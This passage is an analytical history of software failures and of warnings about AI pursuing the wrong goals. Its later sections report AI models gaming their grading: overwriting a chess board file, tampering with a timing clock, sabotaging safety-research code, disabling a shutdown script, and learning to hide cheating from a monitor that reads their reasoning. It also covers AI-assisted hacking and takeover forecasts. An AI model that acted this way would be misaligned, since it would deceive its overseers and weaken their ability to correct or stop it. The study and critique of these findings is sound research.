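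The panel had other supporters. Adams's *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* quotes the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who saw "no reason why we could not build" such software with existing methods. Brooks also asked how good the defence had to be, since stopping 99.9% of 10,000 warheads would still let ten through. Parnas answered that people would have to know with high confidence how good it was and that it would not fail completely. An executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories compared the system to the telephone network, which was already vast and reliable. But the engineers who ran the network wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when first connected, even after rigorous tests.

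The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), written for Congress, mostly supported Parnas's view. It found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. SDI officials replied that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence had also entered service without complete tests.

The government dropped the plan for a full shield in 1993, so nobody found out who was right. The panel's comparison with missiles has a weakness, though, because missiles fail separately if their parts do, while groups of satellites running the same program could all mistake the same new decoy for a warhead. Giving each group a different program would help only partly. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write a program for the same missile-defence problem without consulting one another, then ran a million tests.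 The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

### Perrow on tight coupling

The panel's preference for loosely connected parts fits a theory from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which Sagan applied to nuclear warnings. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see, and tightly coupled if each step follows so directly from the last that nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture does not stop the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

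Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Perrow concluded that extra safety devices can make a system more dangerous, because each one adds connections that people may misunderstand.

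Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed with Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents, and attributed this to constant training and the freedom of junior staff to stop an operation. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. It is more useful as a guide to what to examine, which in a computer network is how far a fault can spread before a person can interrupt it.

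### Four failures that spread

The Morris worm is the oldest famous case. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, using guessed passwords and flaws in common software. He apparently meant it to spread quietly. It was supposed to stop if it found another copy already on a machine, but he had it ignore this rule one time in seven, in case administrators faked a copy to keep it out. This was so often that copies built up on machines until they could do nothing else. The worm reached perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet, though the figure of 6,000 began as a guess. It ran on only two kinds of machine, so it could not infect the others. Programmers at several universities had a fix within about a day, but many sites had disconnected from the network for safety and could not receive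 it.

A worm can spread very fast because every infected machine starts scanning for others to infect. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, it would have reached the 75,000 machines it eventually infected after about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. It took about ten minutes to reach most of them because its own traffic clogged the network.

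The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened without a faulty program. An American investment fund used software to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the share market. The software sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume and made the fund's software sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, mostly within a few minutes. Then the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about twenty minutes. American regulators gave this account, but some economists think it puts too much blame on the fund, and prosecutors later charged a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

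On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, began using new software that a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. The signal that started the new program on those seven started a forgotten old program on the eighth, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which started the old program on those as well. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

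CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. The file used 21 pieces of information, but the program reading it supplied only 20. This mismatch had existed for months without causing harm, because earlier files accepted any value for the last item and so the program never checked it. The new file made the program check the last item, which caused it to read memory it should not have and crash. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too, and usually crashed again on restarting. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

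| | Cause | Speed | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A program that copied itself too often | Hours | Perhaps 6,000 computers | A few days |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Trading programs reacting to one another | Minutes | Almost 1,000 points off the Dow | About 20 minutes; exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old software left on one server | 45 minutes | $460 million, at one firm | Investors rescued it within days; a rival took it over in 2013 |
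| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty file sent to every customer | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | About ten days for nearly all of them |

Only the flash crash clearly fits Perrow's theory, since the harm came from programs that each worked as intended. At Knight and CrowdStrike, somebody made a simple mistake that ordinary precautions would have caught or contained. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of its customers' machines, it would have disabled roughly 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The damage in these cases came much more from tight coupling than from complexity. This is fairly encouraging, because loosening a connection is easier than understanding everything that might pass through it.

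Recovery depended on whether people could undo the damage remotely. A five-second pause was enough for the futures market because prices could rise again. CrowdStrike's customers had to send staff to many of the machines to restart each one and delete the file by hand.

Trading pauses have problems of their own, as Perrow would have expected. After 2010, American regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall in prices set off nearly 1,300 of them. Because shares held by some investment funds had stopped trading, traders could not work out what those funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell much further than those of the shares they held.

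### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so that 65 meant 1965. Their programs often remained in use for decades. In 2000 such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1950 as 00 − 50 = −50. Companies and governments worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and correcting these dates, about $100 billion of it in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, although some people had expected power cuts, bank failures and even accidental missile launches.

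The date problem caused real errors. As early as 1997, a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Some faults remained despite the repairs. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months, and 154 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. An attempted fix for the date problem caused American spy satellites to send unreadable data for about three days.

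Countries that spent little on fixing the Year 2000 bug give some indication of what would have happened without repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and did much less than the United States, but had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin used such comparisons, along with the experience of small businesses that did nothing, to argue that much of the money was wasted. He also argued that organisations could have waited to fix many minor systems until they failed.

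This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries that started late depended less on old custom-built programs and bought much of their software from American companies that had already corrected it. Small businesses also benefited when their banks and suppliers made repairs. Without repairs, large banks, insurers and tax offices that constantly calculated with dates would probably have had serious trouble. The forecasts of general collapse were much less well founded, since many power stations and aircraft contain computers that never use the year, and a wrong date on an invoice does not shut down the company that receives it.

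The repairs therefore probably prevented many expensive failures, but not a catastrophe. The problem was also unusually easy to organise against, because everybody knew what the fault was and exactly when it would cause failures. A similar problem is due on 19 January 2038, when older systems that count seconds from the start of 1970 will reach the largest number they can store, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion.

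### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

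Whether five such outages in a week could be a coincidence depends on how common they are. If they happen at random, once a week on average, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. If they average one a month, the yearly chance falls to about 1 in 4,300. There is no agreed count of outages this prominent, so the cluster alone is weak evidence that they had a common cause.

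A shared cause can also make outages more common, even when they don't trigger one another. Organisations are hurrying to install patches (software corrections) for flaws that AI has found, and the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this work. In 1990 Adams cited estimates that fixing one error has a 5% to 50% chance of introducing another. If every new error also needs fixing, 100 flaws require between about 105 and 200 repairs. Modern testing has probably improved on the worst of these figures, but AI has found more flaws to fix, and testers have less time for each patch when attackers may find the same flaw.

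### AI and cyberattacks

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

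A week later the UK AI Security Institute published a more worrying result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute had given two of the best models, both from OpenAI, a simulated company network to break into. The testers had secured the network and planted no weaknesses in it. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to get in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

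The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A company with alert staff might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. But even if most real attempts failed, an attacker could try 1,000 networks at $168 each, or $168,000 in total, and would need only a few successes to profit.

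The two British reports are consistent, because the NCSC described what criminals were doing with the models they could get. The best open models are some months behind the leading ones, so the methods in the institute's test may soon be available to more people. AI could also weaken one of the protections that limited the Morris worm. Morris wrote the worm for two kinds of computer, and it could not adapt to a third. An AI agent that does its own research might find a different way into each machine, so a mixture of systems would stop it less reliably.

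Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they still have to install the patches. A company that tests each patch on 1% of its computers avoids a failure like CrowdStrike's but leaves the other 99% exposed during the test. Automated attacks make that delay more dangerous. Companies can reduce both risks by dividing their networks so that an intruder or a bad patch in one part cannot reach the rest, and by keeping a way to restore computers that no longer start.

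## Early warnings about machines that pursue the wrong goal

The Patriot battery and the Therac-25 harmed people because their programs contained mistakes. Around 1960 a different worry arose, that a machine could follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result nobody wanted. This became a practical question when computers began to learn, because the maker of a learning machine sets its goal but doesn't specify how to reach it.

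### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program to play checkers (draughts) in his spare time. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the program could play by 1952, and Samuel improved it by hand for some years before wondering whether the machine could make the improvements itself. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how he got it to do so.

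No computer could play out every possible game. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10⁴⁰, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

score = w₀ × piece advantage + w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + w₁₆ × f₁₆

Each f measures a feature of the board, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other. Each w is a weight for how much that feature matters.

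The program scored each move by the worst position that the opponent's reply could produce, because the opponent could prevent it from reaching the best one. Suppose one move could lead to a position worth +20 or −7, depending on the reply, and another to +4 or −3. The program would compare −7 with −3 and play the second move.

The program learned in two ways. One was to save positions with their scores. If a saved score came from searching three moves ahead, and the program reached that position three moves into a later search, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 saved positions, it played good openings but an ordinary middle game.

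The other way was to change the weights. After each move the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now reached by looking ahead. If a position it had scored at 5 now seemed to be worth 9, the formula had scored it too low, so the program raised the weights of features that had counted in the position's favour and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. The program also dropped features that proved useless and tried others from a reserve list of 22. One version, Alpha, learned this way while playing against another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during a game. When Alpha won, Beta received its weights. After three defeats the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it away from a bad line of development.

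After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program could play checkers better than Samuel, although he had not told it how to beat him. Samuel was not a champion, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, a 1967 follow-up, he reported that the program still could not outplay the masters.

Samuel did not let the program change w₀, the weight on pieces, because that weight defined its task. He noted that if the programmer reversed its sign, the machine would play "give-away" checkers, where the goal is to lose one's pieces, and that learning could only make it better at this. The learning procedure could not have corrected the error, since it evaluated all the other weights using a score that depended on w₀.

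### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, who had written to the car workers' union about automatic factories, used checkers programs as evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which the journal *Science* published that May. He rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His case can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

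1. Machines that learn find strategies their makers did not foresee.
2. They act faster than people can understand and judge what they are doing.
3. People often give an incomplete description of what they want.
4. A machine may therefore carry out a mistaken purpose before anyone can correct it.

To support the first premise, Wiener pointed out that checkers programs beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. On the second, he conceded that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it had finished the job. In that case, an off switch would be of little use because the operator would not know when to press it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

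He illustrated the third premise with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He also warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making bottles he could not sell. His gravest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. It would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

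The bottle factory is a poor example, because an owner would surely notice six months of unsold bottles. The argument is strong only where all three premises hold and the damage is permanent, as with the war machine. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and thought that nothing could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. This is a separate and weaker claim, because it treats disobedience as a result of intelligence itself, and he supported it only with a remark about Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans.

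### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer supplied.

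This is a fair answer to the comparison with slaves, but none of Wiener's three premises requires a machine to have a will. The words "as specified in advance" don't remove the problem, because a programmer can specify something other than what he wants. A checkers program with a reversed sign, which Samuel himself had described a year earlier, would have no will of its own and would give away its pieces while following its instructions perfectly. It is a better example of Wiener's point than any of Wiener's own. The subsidiary intentions are a problem too, since someone may approve of a goal but object to the steps a machine finds for reaching it.

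Samuel was more persuasive about responsibility. In 1981 he drafted comments on a Wiener paper from about 1952 for an editor of Wiener's works. Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". But he agreed with the paper that the danger in machines was an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to what Wiener meant in 1960 by a mistaken purpose. The two men seem to have disagreed mainly about whether people would notice their mistakes in time. Samuel was right about the computers of 1981, few of which learned anything.

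### Was Turing alarmed?

Alan Turing had discussed machines taking control in two BBC radio talks in 1951, nine years before Wiener's article. In one, he said that if machines came to think better than people, humanity would feel humbled even if it could keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought this danger was "remote but not astronomically remote", and likely to come within a thousand years if it came at all. In the other, he argued that thinking machines would soon surpass people because they would not die and could become smarter by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

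Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks from AI, counts him among the computer scientists who gave warnings. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the passages as "comic-strip stuff". Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* describes him as "a voice of sanity" at a time when newspapers predicted that computers would turn people into "degenerate serfs", and takes his mention of Butler as a sign of irony. Diane Proudfoot similarly argued in *Mocking AI Panic* that he was making fun of such fears.

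*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) accepts that Turing was being ironic but holds that he was also serious, because he made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, in technical papers as well as on the radio. According to Gonçalves, Turing's target was intellectuals who took their own superiority for granted, and he hoped that learning machines would spread power more evenly. This reading fits the evidence best. Turing could expect machines to overtake people without being frightened by it, although he said that the prospect "can give us anxiety".

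Oxford University Press also found Turing's timeline reassuring. In 1952 he said that a computer would need at least another 100 years to pass his test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A longer test would be harder to pass, but machines have clearly progressed faster than Turing expected.

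Turing did not explain why machines that think better than people would take control instead of just answering questions, which is a larger gap in his argument than its dates.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, explained how machines might pull ahead so quickly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

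The weakest premise is that each improvement makes the next one possible with similar effort. A machine that designs better than any person might still find it very hard to design something better than itself. If every redesign makes a machine 10% more capable, 50 redesigns make it about 117 times as capable (1.1⁵⁰). If each gain is only half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good's definitions are consistent with both outcomes.

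Good (1962) expected large gains because he guessed that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, they could build a baby Newton for a small percentage more money. Human brains do differ much less in size than their owners do in achievement, but that does not show that the next step would be cheap for engineers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of current research on AI risk, accepts much of Good's argument but still considers it an open problem how much a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. Good was also too optimistic about timing, since he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

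Good opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His later writing was warier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, collects some of it. In 1970 he explained why Turing's off switch might fail. A machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch its "motivation", as they do with politicians. In a 1998 biographical note, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding back.

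In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro gave a reason for Good's scheming machine to stay switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a simpler version, in which a robot told to fetch coffee has reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. The robot needs no will to live, because avoiding the switch is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, derived from a harmless instruction. This reasoning also fills the gap in Turing's argument, at least for machines that plan ahead towards a goal. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they do not want.

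### Weizenbaum's different objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried about machines that worked well. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing people's statements as questions. His secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might treat patients.

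This disturbed Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", such as judging court cases and treating the mentally ill. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum replied that much of what a judge knows comes from living as a human being among others. But his main point was that what computers can do does not settle what they ought to do. Even if a program passed good sentences, the defendant would not be judged by someone who understands what prison means and can answer for the decision.

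He also objected to research on speech recognition, partly because it would make it much easier for governments to listen to telephone calls. He thought Wiener's warning about machines nobody could follow had already come true in large programs that many people had written over several years and that none of them understood.

In a harsh review, McCarthy complained that the book's moralising was vehement but vague. He had a point, because Weizenbaum gave no clear test for which tasks demand wisdom. Weizenbaum's rule is also hard to defend where the alternative is worse, such as when a patient would otherwise have no therapist. It is more convincing for decisions that somebody must answer for, such as killing or imprisoning people. Biden and Xi's 2024 commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons follows this principle. Weizenbaum's objection applies even to a machine that does exactly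 what its makers want, so better alignment would not answer it.

### Why the warnings had little effect, and how they returned

Newspapers reported Wiener's warnings but, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, treated him as a better-educated Samuel Butler. Weeks before his death in March 1964, he told U.S. News & World Report in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that computers could get the upper hand through people's "intellectual laziness". But computer makers had an interest in calming customers, and Samuel (1962), who worked at IBM, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In October 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) introduced the subject to readers of *Fortune* with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, which made it seem like an ancient superstition.

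The early warnings were probably neglected mainly because the machines were so limited. Researchers had promised automatic translation and general problem-solving within a few years, and governments cut funding when these did not arrive. Most useful programs followed rules that people had written out, so they failed in ordinary ways, through bad code and bad data. In 1970 Good called for an association to study safeguards and hoped that people would have discussed them thoroughly by 1980. But even a convinced reader could have done little, because nobody had a powerful learning machine to test. The neglect was therefore reasonable for a long time, though it delayed research on safeguards.

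Good's idea survived among writers about the future. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took it up in a widely read 1993 essay. Members of the Extropians mailing list, founded in 1991, argued about it for years, among them Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a large audience, and Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began to present it to other AI researchers.

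Wiener's influence is harder to trace. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) credits him with raising the concern, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) both quote his sentence about purpose. But later writers may have discovered his work only after reaching the same idea. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* is a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion took place. It seems to treat the strong overlap between the 1960 article and what members had been saying as a new discovery. If people did reach the argument independently, that slightly supports it.

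Researchers now call the subject alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides it into specification failures, in which people give the system the wrong goal, and generalisation failures, in which they give it the right goal but it learns a different one. Wiener described specification failures, which resemble Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) applies this law to AI.

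Wiener's warning did not cover generalisation failures, because he assumed that a machine would at least pursue the purpose put into it. The goal of Samuel's program was a number that anyone could read in the code, whereas the goals of a modern neural network, if it has any, are spread over billions of weights that nobody wrote. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which it had to reach a coin, always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct, but going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training.

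### Models that game their grading

Samuel's program could only make legal moves, so its mistakes affected only the game. In a 2025 experiment, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave several language models a similar goal, to win against a very strong chess program, but also let them issue commands on the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and won by cheating in 6%, for instance by overwriting the file that held the board position.

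Models also cheat at work they do for their developers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated, returned it, and tampered with the clock that timed the program. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks, perhaps because o3 could see the whole grading program only in the research tasks. The model cheated to raise its score even though it could identify such behaviour as contrary to what the user wanted. When METR asked whether cheating like this matched the user's wishes, o3 answered no all ten times.

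This is the specification failure that Wiener described, since the developers wanted good software but rewarded passing tests. His second premise, about speed, is also partly true. People cannot read everything a model does, but they can have another model read its written reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this caught much of the cheating. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Such training can therefore make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting cheating.

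It is less clear whether small cheats lead to anything worse. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. When they asked it to help with code for safety research, including a tool for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts, though nobody had trained it to do so. They had first given the model documents describing the cheats, so the set-up was partly artificial. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider bad behaviour, although the model still cheated there.

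### Sceptics and the off switch

Palisade also tested Good's prediction about off switches. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. Some models disabled the script so that they could finish. In the first tests, o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models might just be confused, since they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting in their tests. Palisade later found that explicit instructions did not stop the resistance with some other models and wordings. The behaviour seems to come from pursuing the task, as with Russell's coffee robot, and there is little sign of a wish to survive, but resistance could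 make a machine harder to stop whatever its cause.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, criticized research on scheming AI more broadly, comparing it with 1970s studies in which psychologists believed that apes had learned sign language. Those psychologists had relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls, and described animals in human terms. The paper found the same habits in studies where researchers pressed a model to pursue a goal at any cost and then reported that it schemed. The criticism applies well to some of the shutdown tests, but much less to the cheating on programming tasks, which models did without encouragement and which METR counted over many runs.

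### METR's review and Christiano's warning

By 2026 developers were publishing their own assessments of these risks. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. In October METR examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples left out of the public version led it to suspect that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

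A safety case that rests on a model's limited ability gets weaker with each more capable model. Wiener had expected this in general terms. He thought the brain would long remain better than the machine at some level of thinking, but that this level would keep rising.

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training models in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. The ratings serve the same purpose as the score in Samuel's program. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He said this was because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading.

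The evidence for the reason behind Christiano's forecast is good, but it only partly supports the forecast. Tampering with a clock to pass a test does not show that a model would pursue a goal for months, hide it from its developers, or cooperate with other models against people. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution, which machines have not gone through. This repeats Samuel's answer, and Russell's reply still applies, because a machine could seek control as a means to some other goal. A stronger objection to Christiano's forecast is that cheating annoys customers, so developers have a commercial reason to reduce it and can measure whether they succeed. That helps with cheating people notice, but not with cheating that graders miss, which training may even reward.

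## How cheaper computing became more capable AI

METR agreed in October 2026 that Anthropic's models posed a low risk, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm. Since the 1970s, some researchers have tried to use the price of computing to predict when machines will become more capable. They estimated how many operations a second a human brain performs and worked out when a computer that fast would become affordable.

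### Moravec's estimates

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus later used, was a Stanford student working on programs that judged distance by comparing two camera images. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's computer was far too slow to do this in real time, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does. He therefore tried to measure computers and nervous systems on one scale in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), and concluded that computers were about a million times too weak. In a second essay that year, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought the gap could close in ten years.

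A million-fold increase in ten years is about 20 doublings, so computing power would have had to double every six months. By Nordhaus's figures, the amount of calculation a dollar could buy grew by only 24% a year between 1975 and 1985, or less than ninefold in ten years. Moravec hoped to connect many processors, but a machine with a thousand processors costs roughly a thousand times as much as a machine with one. At the rates Nordhaus measured, it took until about 2002 for a dollar to buy a million times as much calculation as in 1976.

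Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made a more careful estimate. He started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because its job resembles what robot vision programs do. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

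100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The best supercomputers of 1998 could manage a few per cent of that and cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. A good desktop computer of 1998 did very roughly a billion instructions a second, and increasing this 100,000-fold takes 16.6 doublings. At 18 months each, the doublings would take 25 years, until 2023, which is consistent with his forecast.

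This forecast was accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming card that was too fast for the American export rules, went on sale in 2022 for $1,600 and does about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. These operations are simpler than the instructions Moravec counted, but the card exceeds the speed he forecast by some margin.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is much less certain than the price trend. He assumed that the rest of the brain does as much computation for its size as the retina, and that 100 instructions are enough to reproduce what the retina does with one patch of an image. A 1,000-fold error would move the date by ten doublings, or 15 years.

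### Bostrom's range

Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, counted connections between brain cells instead. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits of information per signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second and treated Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ as the lower limit. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 1.5 × 10¹². Reaching the lower limit would take about six doublings in speed, and Bostrom assumed that each would take between a year and 18 months.

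| Operations a second | Bostrom's forecast | First supercomputer to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | Summit, 2018 |

Both machines were built by the predicted dates, but neither could hold a conversation. Bostrom had thought that researchers would need to work out how to make a computer learn as a brain does, as well as build the hardware. He expected superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which has not yet ended.

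Both men estimated the speed of an adult brain, but training a machine has taken far more computing than their estimates would suggest. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain does about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years. OpenAI used about 15,000 times as many to train GPT-6 Astra.

### The objection from missing ideas

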